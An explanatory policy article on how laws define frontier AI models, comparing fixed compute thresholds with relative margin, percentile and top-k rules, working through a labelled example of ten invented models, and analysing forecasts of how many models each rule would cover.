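# Relative and top-k definitions of frontier AI models

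## Why fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have written rules for the companies that develop them, because lawmakers worry that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or could escape their developers' control. These rules need a test that separates frontier models from the much larger number of ordinary ones. The usual test is an absolute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. A relative definition instead compares models with one another and covers, for example, those close behind the current leader or the ten that rank highest. Much of the interest in relative definitions arises because a fixed threshold that covers a handful of models when a legislature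 adopts it will cover many more a few years later.

### Training compute as a first filter

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, not the speed at which they are performed, and is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has traveled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a developer would need roughly a thousand of these chips running for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand to reach 10^26.

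The case for using training compute in law starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as its compute, data and parameters increase. Practical abilities also improve, but less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose sharply only in versions trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Either way, compute gives a regulator a fair idea of a model's general level but a poor idea of its particular skills.

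A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, whereas test results and user numbers are available only once the model exists. The calculation takes little work, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Training runs that use more compute also generally cost more, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

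Supporters of compute thresholds use them to select models for closer scrutiny, without claiming that every large model is dangerous. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to act as an "initial filter". Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model, and the test results should then determine which precautions the developer must take. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends the same two-stage arrangement on grounds of cost. Without the filter, every new model would need expensive testing for dangerous abilities, which many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford.

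A filter can be imprecise, because passing a few harmless models on to the second stage only leads to some unnecessary testing. It fails if it misses dangerous models or passes on more models than anyone can examine.

### The figures in the law

The first compute threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which told developers to report to the government on any model above 10^26 operations. No model on the market had then reached that figure. The first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. President Trump had by then revoked the order, but the number outlived it. As of December 2026 these are the main thresholds in law or before legislators:

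| Law or proposal | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force since August 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Congress, Great American AI Act | 10^26 FLOP | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
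| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Introduced July 2026; in House committee when last recorded in September |

The American figures agree because the states copied from one another. California's governor vetoed a first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York then amended its RAISE Act to match most of SB 53; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the signing date as 27 March 2026. The amendments removed the original act's minimum of $100 million in computing costs and its coverage of distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of a large one. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that keeps the same definitions and threshold but adds compulsory audits by outside firms, according to Morrison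 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. On 23 July 2026 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee that day. If passed, it would keep the states' threshold but bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in this area. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

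All of these laws concern general-purpose models, and California's definition is typical. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. The European law also adds up compute across stages, and it treats a model above its threshold as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. European authorities can also designate a model below the threshold as risky. The California and New York laws lack this option, according to Sexton (2026) in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*.

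Several of the American texts combine the compute threshold with a test of company size. California applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two upper tiers. The lower starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and the higher at $5 billion and $10 billion. These tests limit the heaviest duties to a few large companies for now. But the dollar amounts are also fixed, so more companies will meet them as the industry's revenue and spending grow.

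### Bigger runs and better algorithms

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* collects estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If a smaller developer always trains with a tenth of the leader's compute, and both grow at this pace, the smaller developer will cross any fixed threshold 17 to 20 months after the leader does. A developer that trains with a hundredth of the leader's compute will cross it about three years after the leader. Any developer whose training compute keeps growing will eventually cross a fixed threshold. At this pace, the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds amounts to only 17 to 20 months of growth.

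Computation also gets cheaper each year, so more companies can afford training runs that only the richest once could. This weakens one of the original attractions of a compute threshold, that it would spare developers with modest budgets. Forecasters expect the number of models above both thresholds to keep rising steeply. Maldonado calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and adds that it blurs the distinction between frontier models and the rest that justified a special regime.

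The other trend is that models below the threshold are becoming more capable, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. The law-journal article cites estimates, for image classifiers and for language models, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched two and a half years later with 10^25, and after three years with about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The nine-month figure is an average drawn from past work, and progress is unlikely to follow it closely. Heim and Koessler think the link between compute and risk may weaken gradually rather than all at once, but even a gradual change is a problem for a fixed number in a statute.

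Better algorithms are one of several reasons a capable model can fall below the threshold. A developer can distill a large model into a smaller one, or shrink it by storing its parameters less precisely or deleting some of them, and keep much of its behavior with a fraction of the compute. Newer "reasoning" models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which doesn't count toward training compute. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning and similar work after the main training run usually takes about 1% of that run's compute, yet together such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Because the share is so small, they conclude that regulators need not count it. They add that counting it is hardly practical, since downstream users fine-tune the same model repeatedly. This is a sensible approach to measurement, but it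 means a model can improve a good deal while its measured training compute stays the same.

So the first trend makes a fixed threshold too broad, and the second makes it too narrow. Moving the threshold cannot fix both problems. Raising it to 10^27 would cover fewer models but miss more of the small, efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Heim and Koessler give reasons for each and say that the right direction "is not obvious". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If models above it turn out to be harmless, or if there are so many that oversight becomes too costly, that would be a reason to raise it. They add that the answer also depends on two factors unrelated to compute: how many malicious actors there are and how well society can absorb an attack.

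Procedures for updating the threshold differ. The European Commission can amend it without a new act of the European Parliament. In California, a state department reassesses the definition every year and may advise the Legislature, which would have to pass a law to change it. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, with a review at least every two years. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, although these are the main reason to lower the threshold. Two years is also a long interval, since at past rates the largest training runs would grow 16- to 25-fold in that time.

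### A fixed staff and a growing list

Each covered model makes work for the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to publish a report on every new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. The department would keep the register and license the private bodies that assess the largest developers. How much the length of the list matters depends on what officials have to do for each model. They can handle many more models when companies only have to publish documents than when officials must test each model before release, at least until someone has to read the documents closely.

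The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that a proposed framework for compulsory testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would constrain developers only as far as the center had the capacity to test their models, and that this capacity would have to keep pace with every frontier release. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. With a fixed threshold and a roughly fixed staff, the time available for each model shrinks every year, including for the most advanced models. Hiring more staff is the right response if many more models really are dangerous, but agency budgets do not grow fourfold a year.

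The alternative is to fix the number of models and let the compute figure move. A legislature would decide roughly how many models its regulator can examine properly, then write a definition that keeps the number of models or developers under oversight close to that. Arguments for compute thresholds already reflect a similar aim. The Transformer article argues for a line that rises slowly, so that only "a handful of the largest AI developers" ever have to comply, and Maldonado wants the legal category to stay limited to a relatively small number of models. The EU Act also describes the abilities it covers by comparison with the most advanced models.

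A legislature could try to keep a compute threshold near the frontier by scheduling increases, for instance fourfold every year. That requires predicting how fast training runs will grow, and such predictions have a poor record. A 2018 analysis estimated that the trend at the time would last another 3.5 to 10 years; a 2022 repeat with better data estimated 8 to 18. Errors in the growth rate also compound. If the threshold rose fourfold a year while training runs doubled, after five years it would be 32 times too high and might cover no model at all. If training runs grew fivefold a year, it would be at about a third of the intended level. A relative definition needs no forecast, because existing models set its threshold.

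A relative definition still depends on how the law ranks models. Ranking by training compute addresses the growing number of covered models, but it misses an efficient model that matches last year's leader with a tenth of the compute. Ranking by measured ability could cover that model, but the regulator would then have to test models before knowing which ones the law covers, and the compute filter was meant to avoid that expense.

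## The kinds of relative definition: margin, percentile and top k

A relative definition compares models on some measure and uses a rule to set the cutoff. A regulator can compare models by training compute or by scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests of what a model can do. A margin rule covers models within a fixed distance of the leader, a percentile rule covers a fixed top share of all models, and a top-k rule covers a fixed number of the top models. Applied to the same list of ten models, such rules can cover as few as one model or as many as seven.

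### Thresholds that move without comparing models

A threshold can change over time without being relative. The simplest case is an absolute figure that a regulator can revise, like the one in the EU AI Act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a compute threshold "intended to rise over time" so that it affects only a few frontier systems. If officials pick each new figure by judgment, that threshold is still absolute, even if the figures closely track the largest training runs.

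A figure can also be indexed, meaning that a formula changes it without a new decision each time. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a dollar limit in US consumer credit law that the government adjusts every year in line with a consumer price index. A compute figure would be indexed too if it rose fourfold each year under a statute, or if it fell as algorithms became more efficient. Hooker lists the European Union's poverty line as another example, but that line is relative. It is set at 60% of median disposable income, so whether a household falls below it depends on what other households earn. It works like a margin rule measured from the middle of the distribution instead of the top.

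The types differ in what would happen to a model if all its rivals disappeared. Its status would stay the same under an absolute or indexed threshold, but under a margin rule, a small model that the law had not covered could become the leader and fall under supervision.

Maldonado's proposal from the summer of 2026 could lead to any of these kinds of definition. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop, in consultation with companies, a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question, and a process for updating it. The proposal contains no margin, percentile or number of models, so the center might write a relative formula or might publish new capability levels periodically. Getting the instruction from Congress would help legally, because US courts reject an agency's claim to power over a matter of great economic or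 political significance unless Congress clearly granted that power. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that defining frontier AI could plausibly count as such a matter in some settings. The institute notes in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that a definition can also use a model's deployment context and "epistemic elements", which concern what people know about the model, but the relative rules proposed so far mostly use compute or capability.

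### Margins in capability

The first relative descriptions of frontier AI compared models' abilities without using numbers. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) required a frontier model to be close to, or above, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and to differ from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. The second requirement excludes a near-copy of an existing model, even one that is just as capable.

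A year later, leading AI companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary promises about managing the risks of their models. The promises concern general-purpose models and systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and the EU AI Act uses nearly the same wording. To turn such a description into a test, a law would need a score S for each model, the best score S* among existing models, and a margin d in points:

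covered if S ≥ S* − d

Read literally, the Seoul wording sets d at zero and covers only the leader and any model that ties with it. The plural "models" suggests a group, but the definition does not specify how large the group is or how a company should measure a match. This vagueness matters less in a voluntary promise than it would in a law with penalties.

Benchmark points are an awkward unit for a legal margin. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and as models approach it, the gaps between them shrink, so a six-point margin covers more and more models. The same models may be thirty points apart on a harder benchmark.

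A margin can also be a length of time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside auditors to examine leading AI companies, counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its results across many benchmarks trail the best ones by a year at most. If L is the permitted lag and S*(t − L) is the best score that any model had reached by that earlier date, the rule is:

covered if S ≥ S*(t − L)

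The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses a similar test. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or in tests of high-risk abilities. A model therefore loses its frontier status once a better one has been widely deployed for 12 months. Under the Forum's wording, a model that a company keeps internal does not affect the cutoff, however capable it is.

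No version has become standard. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues found no agreed definition of frontier AI in their November 2026 white paper, *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. They sorted the main definitions by whether they rest on relative capability, capability combined with risk, or training compute.

### Margins in compute

Heim and Koessler suggested in 2024 that a law could tie its compute threshold to the highest-compute model in existence, or set it one order of magnitude below that model. It would then rise automatically, though they still wanted regulators to be able to adjust it. The general form of a compute margin is:

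covered if C ≥ R / 10^w

Here C is the model's training compute, R is the reference model's compute, and w is the width of the margin in orders of magnitude. With w = 1, the rule covers every model with at least a tenth of the leader's compute. The fraction is about a third with w = 0.5 and about 3% with w = 1.5. The margin is a ratio because compute grows by multiplication. A gap of 10^25 FLOP is 20% of the leader's compute when the leader is at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 1% when the leader is at 10^27.

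Heim and Koessler discuss where to set a fixed compute threshold, but their reasoning is also relevant to the choice of w. They consider it most important to include models larger than any before them (roughly w = 0), because nobody can predict those models' abilities well. A threshold that also includes models at the current frontier (roughly w = 1) lets a government verify developers' claims that those models lack dangerous abilities. Lowering the threshold by another factor of ten (roughly w = 2) guards against abilities that nobody has yet discovered, but it burdens more developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

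*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how such a rule would work and calls it a "frontier-connected" threshold. At the start of each three-month period, the regulator would note the largest existing model. Any model trained during that period would be subject to extra reporting or transparency requirements if it was larger than that model or within one order of magnitude of it. Kumar and Manning also tried widths of 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and forecast a roughly steady number of covered models for each. They offered the rule as an illustration, not as draft legislation.

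A regulator could use as its reference the most capable model that testing has shown to lack dangerous abilities, instead of the largest model, and cover only models that developers expect to surpass it. The covered group would then shrink as testing cleared stronger models. The Institute for Law & AI compares comparative definitions of frontier AI to the US Food and Drug Administration's treatment of generic drugs, where a manufacturer that shows enough similarity to an approved drug gets a less rigorous review. Similarity is harder to establish for AI models, because a new model may surpass the cleared one with less compute if it has a better algorithm or better data. A regulator would need commercially sensitive details to find that out.

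### Percentiles

A percentile rule appears in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that develops language models. It suggests focusing on models that score in the upper percentiles on a regularly updated set of benchmarks for capability, safety or risk. Each modality, such as text or images, would have its own cutoff. Hooker, who headed the company's research lab, gives a figure in the longer essay behind the paper: auditors could concentrate on the top 5 to 10% of models. If r is a model's rank, with 1 the highest, N is the number of models in the ranking, and p is the chosen share, the rule is:

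covered if r ≤ p × N

Hooker's version ranks models by an index of several measures, which may include compute. A government worried about biological weapons would include tests of biological knowledge, and it could add a general measure such as people's ratings of a model's open-ended answers. It could change the measures as its concerns changed. Using several measures makes the ranking less dependent on any single flawed one, but officials have to decide how much each counts.

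A percentile fixes the share of models that get extra scrutiny, so the number changes with the total. Five percent of 200 models is ten, and five percent of 2,000 is a hundred. This conflicts with Hooker's claim that a percentile would ensure "a guaranteed number of models" for extra scrutiny each year, giving new government safety institutes a predictable workload that would help them build technical skill.

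The result also depends on who compiles the list. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models, which Kumar and Manning used for their forecasts. A model qualifies if it has over 1,000 citations, cost more than $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a record on a recognized benchmark or has undisputed historical importance. If the cost criterion fell to $100,000, the list would gain many small models, and the top 5% would include more of the large ones even though the large models had not changed. A regulator using percentiles would therefore need a reliable count of thousands of models that it does not want to supervise.

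### Top k

A top-k rule fixes the number directly:

covered if fewer than k models rank higher

A top-k rule ranks models by compute or measured capability and covers exactly the first k, unless models tie for kth place. The gaps between models don't matter, so a top-ten rule covers the tenth model even if it is far behind the ninth, and excludes the eleventh even if it nearly matches the tenth.

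Few or no published writers advocate a top-k definition, even among those who want a short list. This may be partly because a top-10 rule, for example, would draw an arbitrary line between the tenth and eleventh models. The closest political equivalent is the British Labour government's commitment to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) quotes from the party's 2024 program. The commitment doesn't specify a number, so a margin rule that covered five companies would also satisfy it.

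If models are ranked by capability, the regulator has to give every plausible candidate the same tests, because it cannot rank one model without knowing how the others scored.

### Ten invented models

The example below shows the differences using ten invented models and their scores on an imaginary benchmark.

| Model | Compute (10^26 FLOP) | Score | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 92 | 1 |
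| B | 30 | 90 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 88 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 89 | 3 |
| E | 6 | 80 | 4 |
| F | 4 | 78 | 2 |
| G | 2 | 86 | 5 |
| H | 1.5 | 70 | 6 |
| I | 0.8 | 68 | 4 |
| J | 0.3 | 75 | 5 |

The next table applies the American absolute threshold and then the relative rules.

| Rule | Models covered | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | A to H | 6 |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude of the largest | A, B, C | 2 |
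| Within 1 order of magnitude of the largest | A to E | 4 |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude of the largest | A to G | 5 |
| Within 6 points of the best score | A, B, C, D, G | 4 |
| Top 10% by score | A | 1 |
| Top 3 by compute | A, B, C | 2 |
| Top 3 by score | A, B, D | 3 |

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover all ten models. Critics of compute thresholds worry about efficient models like G, which scores six points more than E with a third of the compute. A compute margin of one order of magnitude covers E and misses G, while the six-point margin covers G and misses E. Five percent of ten models is half a model, so a percentile rule on a short list also needs a rounding convention.

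The margin of half an order of magnitude and the top-three rule by compute happen to cover the same models. If D had used 16 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 8, it would join A, B and C under the margin rule but stay out of the top three. If B and C did not exist, the margin rule would cover only A, while the top three would be A, D and E.

Now suppose developer 1 releases an eleventh model, K, with 200 × 10^26 FLOP and a score of 94. Under the absolute threshold, the list grows from eight models to nine. Under the margin of one order of magnitude, the cutoff rises from 5 to 20 × 10^26 FLOP, which leaves K, A, B and C, so one company's larger training run cuts the number of supervised developers from four to two. The top three by compute become K, A and B. Under the six-point rule, the cutoff rises to 88 and G drops out, though neither G nor any of the other models that dropped out has changed.

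### Choices that every rule must make

A formula must specify a date for the reference as well as a distance from it. If the reference followed the leader in real time, K's release would move the cutoff immediately. Kumar and Manning's three-month freeze delays such changes but makes the cutoff slightly less accurate. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they grow 40 to 50% in three months, so a margin of one order of magnitude widens to about 1.2 orders at most before the regulator updates the reference. With yearly updates, it would widen to 1.6 or 1.7. These figures are based on average growth, but in practice records come in jumps, as K's did.

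Drafters must also choose when to compare a model with the reference. The most capable systems take months to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so the reference can change during a training run.

A law must then specify which models can set the reference and which ones it can cover, and the two groups may differ. Kumar and Manning note that neither the EU nor the US would regulate a model that its developer trained and offered only in another jurisdiction, such as China. Suppose that A is such a model. If A still serves as the reference, the one-order-of-magnitude rule covers B, C, D and E. If A doesn't count, B becomes the reference, the cutoff falls to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule also covers F. Under the top-three rule by compute, the law covers only B and C if A takes one of the three places, and B, C and D if it doesn't.

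Models that a company uses internally but has not released raise a similar difficulty. Kumar and Manning count only released models, but a rule that does so could leave the most advanced model unsupervised until its release. Counting internal models would require developers to disclose them, and would raise the cutoff for everyone else based on a model that outsiders cannot examine. A law could also cover internal models without using them as the reference.

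Cohere observes that code models and biological models have typically used less compute than language models, so a single ranking by compute would rarely include them. President Biden's 2023 order addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A relative rule could similarly rank each category separately, but it would then cover more models. For example, the top three in each of four categories would make twelve models.

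A law can cover individual models or developers. In the example, the three developers with the largest models are 1, 2 and 3. If the law covers everything they make, it includes models A, B, C, D and F, even though F scores lower than E and G, which belong to other companies. Ranking individual models avoids this, but one company can then take several places, as developer 1 does in the top three by compute. Lawmakers must also decide whether a smaller or fine-tuned version of a model counts separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies its definition to systems as well as models, so a model that falls short on its own might qualify once a company adds tools and software.

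Finally, the law must specify when a model leaves supervision. If the regulator checks a model's status only at release, D and E keep their duties for as long as they remain on the market, and the number of supervised models grows with each generation even if the number of new ones stays the same. If the regulator rechecks every quarter, K's release soon frees both D and E, though people may go on using them for years. A middle option is a buffer, in which a model enters supervision if it is within one order of magnitude of the largest model and leaves only when it falls more than 1.5 orders below. The exit level after K's release would then be about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so D would stay and E would leave. The law must also cover the withdrawal of the largest model. If developer 1 withdrew K from the market, a reference tied to the largest model "to date" would stay at 200 × 10^26 FLOP, while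 one tied to the largest model on sale would fall back to 50 × 10^26 and bring D and E under supervision again.

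## Whether a relative definition keeps the number of models constant

Supporters of relative definitions expect the number of covered models to stay about the same from year to year. Two forecasts from spring 2025 compared a margin in training compute with fixed thresholds. Both projected far fewer models within the margin than above the thresholds, and a much flatter trend. These results come mostly from assumptions about how the industry divides its compute among models. In practice, the number within the margin nearly tripled in one year and fell by a third in another. A top-k rule fixes the number of models covered at any one time, but the number of new models that need a first examination still varies.

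### Kumar and Manning's forecast

For their April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database to work out how developers had divided training compute between large and small models in past years. They then projected the total compute that developers would use to train released models each year up to 2028, assuming it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They split each year's total among models of different sizes according to the past pattern and counted the models above a given threshold. Because several inputs were uncertain, they reported a median and a 90% interval for each result.

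In the median forecast, the number of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 in 2024 to 165 in 2028, with an interval of 103 to 306. The number within one order of magnitude of the largest model stays at 14 to 16 a year, with an interval of about 6 to 35.

These figures exaggerate the difference between the rules, because the figure for the fixed threshold is a running total of every model so far, while the figure for the margin counts only each year's new models. A running total rises even if developers release the same number of models every year. The medians for the fixed threshold imply about 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The number of new models a regulator has to cover each year therefore slightly more than doubles in three years under the fixed threshold, rather than growing sevenfold, and stays at about 15 under the margin.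 The difference over the four years is still large, at 142 new models against roughly 60.

### Why the relative count is flat

A simplified derivation from Kumar and Manning's assumptions explains the flat line. Let T be the total compute that went into a year's released models, and let s be the largest-model share, the fraction of T that went into the largest one. The largest model then used s × T. In their model, the share of T that goes into models up to a fraction x of the largest one's size is about x^k, with k near 1. If k is exactly 1, models up to half the size of the largest account for half of T, and models up to a tenth of its size account for a tenth.

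Now take a narrow band of model sizes, from x to x + dx. The models in it use T × dx of compute between them, and each uses x × s × T. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the number of models in the band, dx / (s × x). Adding up all the bands from 10^−w to 1 gives the number of models within w orders of magnitude of the largest:

N = w × ln(10) / s

ln(10) is about 2.3. N does not depend on the total T, so it stays the same if the industry uses four times or a hundred times as much compute. Growth raises the compute of the leader and the other models in the same proportion, and the margin grows in that proportion too.

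Kumar and Manning let s vary over a range whose midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.158. At that value the formula gives 7, 15 and 22 models for margins of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, which matches their forecasts. The exact value of k makes little difference, since k = 0.9 and k = 1.1 still give 14 or 15 models for a margin of one order of magnitude. The count depends much more on s, the largest model's share, and halves when s doubles. Their interval of 6 to 35 models corresponds to values of s from about 38% down to 7%.

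The forecast is flat because Kumar and Manning modeled s without a trend. The same margin would cover fewer and fewer models if the industry came to concentrate its compute in one huge run a year, and more if it spread its compute over many runs of similar size.

For a fixed threshold F, the same reasoning gives ln(M/F) / s new models a year, where M is the compute of the largest model. When M grows 4.1-fold annually, this number rises by about nine each year, close to the steps of eight to ten in Kumar and Manning's medians. Their 4.1-fold growth rate may be too high. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip sales are only a rough guide to training runs, but if the largest runs grew at that pace, the number of new models a year under a fixed threshold would rise by about six each year instead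 of nine. Under a margin, the number would stay at 15 in either case.

### How steady the share has been

Kumar and Manning's historical data can be used to check the assumption. The number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. These counts average about 13, close to the forecast, and show no clear direction. But they vary far more than the forecast median, which smooths out the yearly swings a regulator would face. If the formula held exactly, the largest-model share would have been about 33% in 2020 and 12% in 2021. A regulator that had hired staff for seven models in 2020 would have faced almost three times as many the next year. Four years are also too few to rule out a slow trend.

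Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published that May, a few weeks after Kumar and Manning's forecast, used a different method. It estimated the largest training run of each future year from the cost of the biggest computing cluster, the computing power a dollar buys, and the length of a training run. It then drew the sizes of other models from the sizes that models have had, relative to the largest, since 2010. It did this for a median scenario that continues past trends and for two plausible extremes.

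| Scenario for 2030 | Largest cluster | Notable models that year | All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | Models that year above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 528 | 56 |

This comparison also mixes a running total with a yearly number. The median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028, so there would be about 20 new models in 2026, 50 in 2027 and nearly 80 in both 2028 and 2029. In the same scenario, the yearly number of models above a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11% a year, which implies six or seven in 2025 and 11 in 2030. At that rate, it takes more than six years to double.

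Epoch AI's analysts chose the number of models near the leader as an input for each scenario rather than deriving it, and they call the historical trend behind the 11% figure weak. The conservative figure of 3 is the median of all years since 2010, while the aggressive figure of 56 is closer to the rapid increase between 2019 and 2024. Their median scenario does fit the formula, since total training compute is about five times the largest run, which makes s about 0.2 and N about 11.5.

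The relative count is proportionally more uncertain than the count above a fixed threshold. The aggressive scenario has about nine times as many models above 10^26 as the conservative one, but 19 times as many near the leader. When the analysts tested their method on past data, its two-year predictions for high fixed thresholds were off by about five models on average. An error of five hardly matters when a law covers 235 models, but it matters a good deal to an agency that expected 11. A margin removes most of the upward trend, but an agency still cannot know its caseload a few years ahead.

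### Counts for 2025 and 2026

In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that may have been. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 23 such models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, or about 34 in mid-2025, so their forecast for the fixed threshold was on track. Both counts rest on the same group's estimates, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the forecast.

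The largest model on the list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Five of the models new in 2025 have estimates of at least a tenth of that: Grok 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Another five from the same months have no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So between five and ten models reached that threshold in about half a year, which would be 10 to 20 over a full year. Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 is within that range, but the six or seven that Epoch's median scenario implies for 2025 is below it.

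A summary page that Epoch AI updated in 2026 still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than 10% above Grok 3, although the same page estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year over the long run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains part of the pause. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than its predecessor because it lacked the chips for a much larger run and could improve the model more cheaply in later stages of training. Epoch analyst Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

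When the largest model's training compute stops growing, a margin rule behaves like a fixed threshold. The cutoff stays at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in this case, and more developers pass it each year as they catch up. The list of models then keeps growing, which the relative definition was supposed to prevent, until somebody trains a larger model.

The leader's compute may also have grown without outsiders knowing. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, and Epoch AI treats even its "confident" estimates as accurate only to within a factor of three. By the formula above, a threefold error in the leader's compute changes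 the yearly count by seven models, so a margin meant to cover 15 models could cover 8 or 22. A regulator that can demand the figures avoids most of this error, unless the leader is a foreign developer with no duty to provide them.

### New models and models under supervision

The yearly count measures how many new models a regulator must deal with, but the total number under supervision also depends on how long each model stays covered. If each model permanently keeps the status it gets at release, and nobody withdraws a model, a margin that takes in 15 models a year covers 60 after four years and 150 after ten.

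If the regulator keeps rechecking, models stop qualifying as the largest run grows. Suppose it grows smoothly by a factor of 4.1 a year. A model that matches the leader at release then falls an order of magnitude behind, and so outside the margin, after about 20 months. Smaller models drop out sooner. The share of models still within the margin therefore falls steadily from all of the newest to none of those older than 20 months. With 15 new models a year, about half of those released in the past 1.6 years qualify, or about 12. If the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the largest models qualify for 30 months and the number settles at about 18.

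A top-k rule reverses this dependence. It fixes the population at k, and the growth rate affects how quickly new models push old ones out. The same assumptions give these approximate figures:

| Rule, with continuous rechecking | Growth of the largest run | New models a year | Covered at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one order of magnitude | 4.1-fold a year | 15 | 12 |
| Within one order of magnitude | 2.5-fold a year | 15 | 18 |
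| Top ten by compute | 4.1-fold a year | 13 | 10 |
| Top ten by compute | 2.5-fold a year | 11 | 10 |

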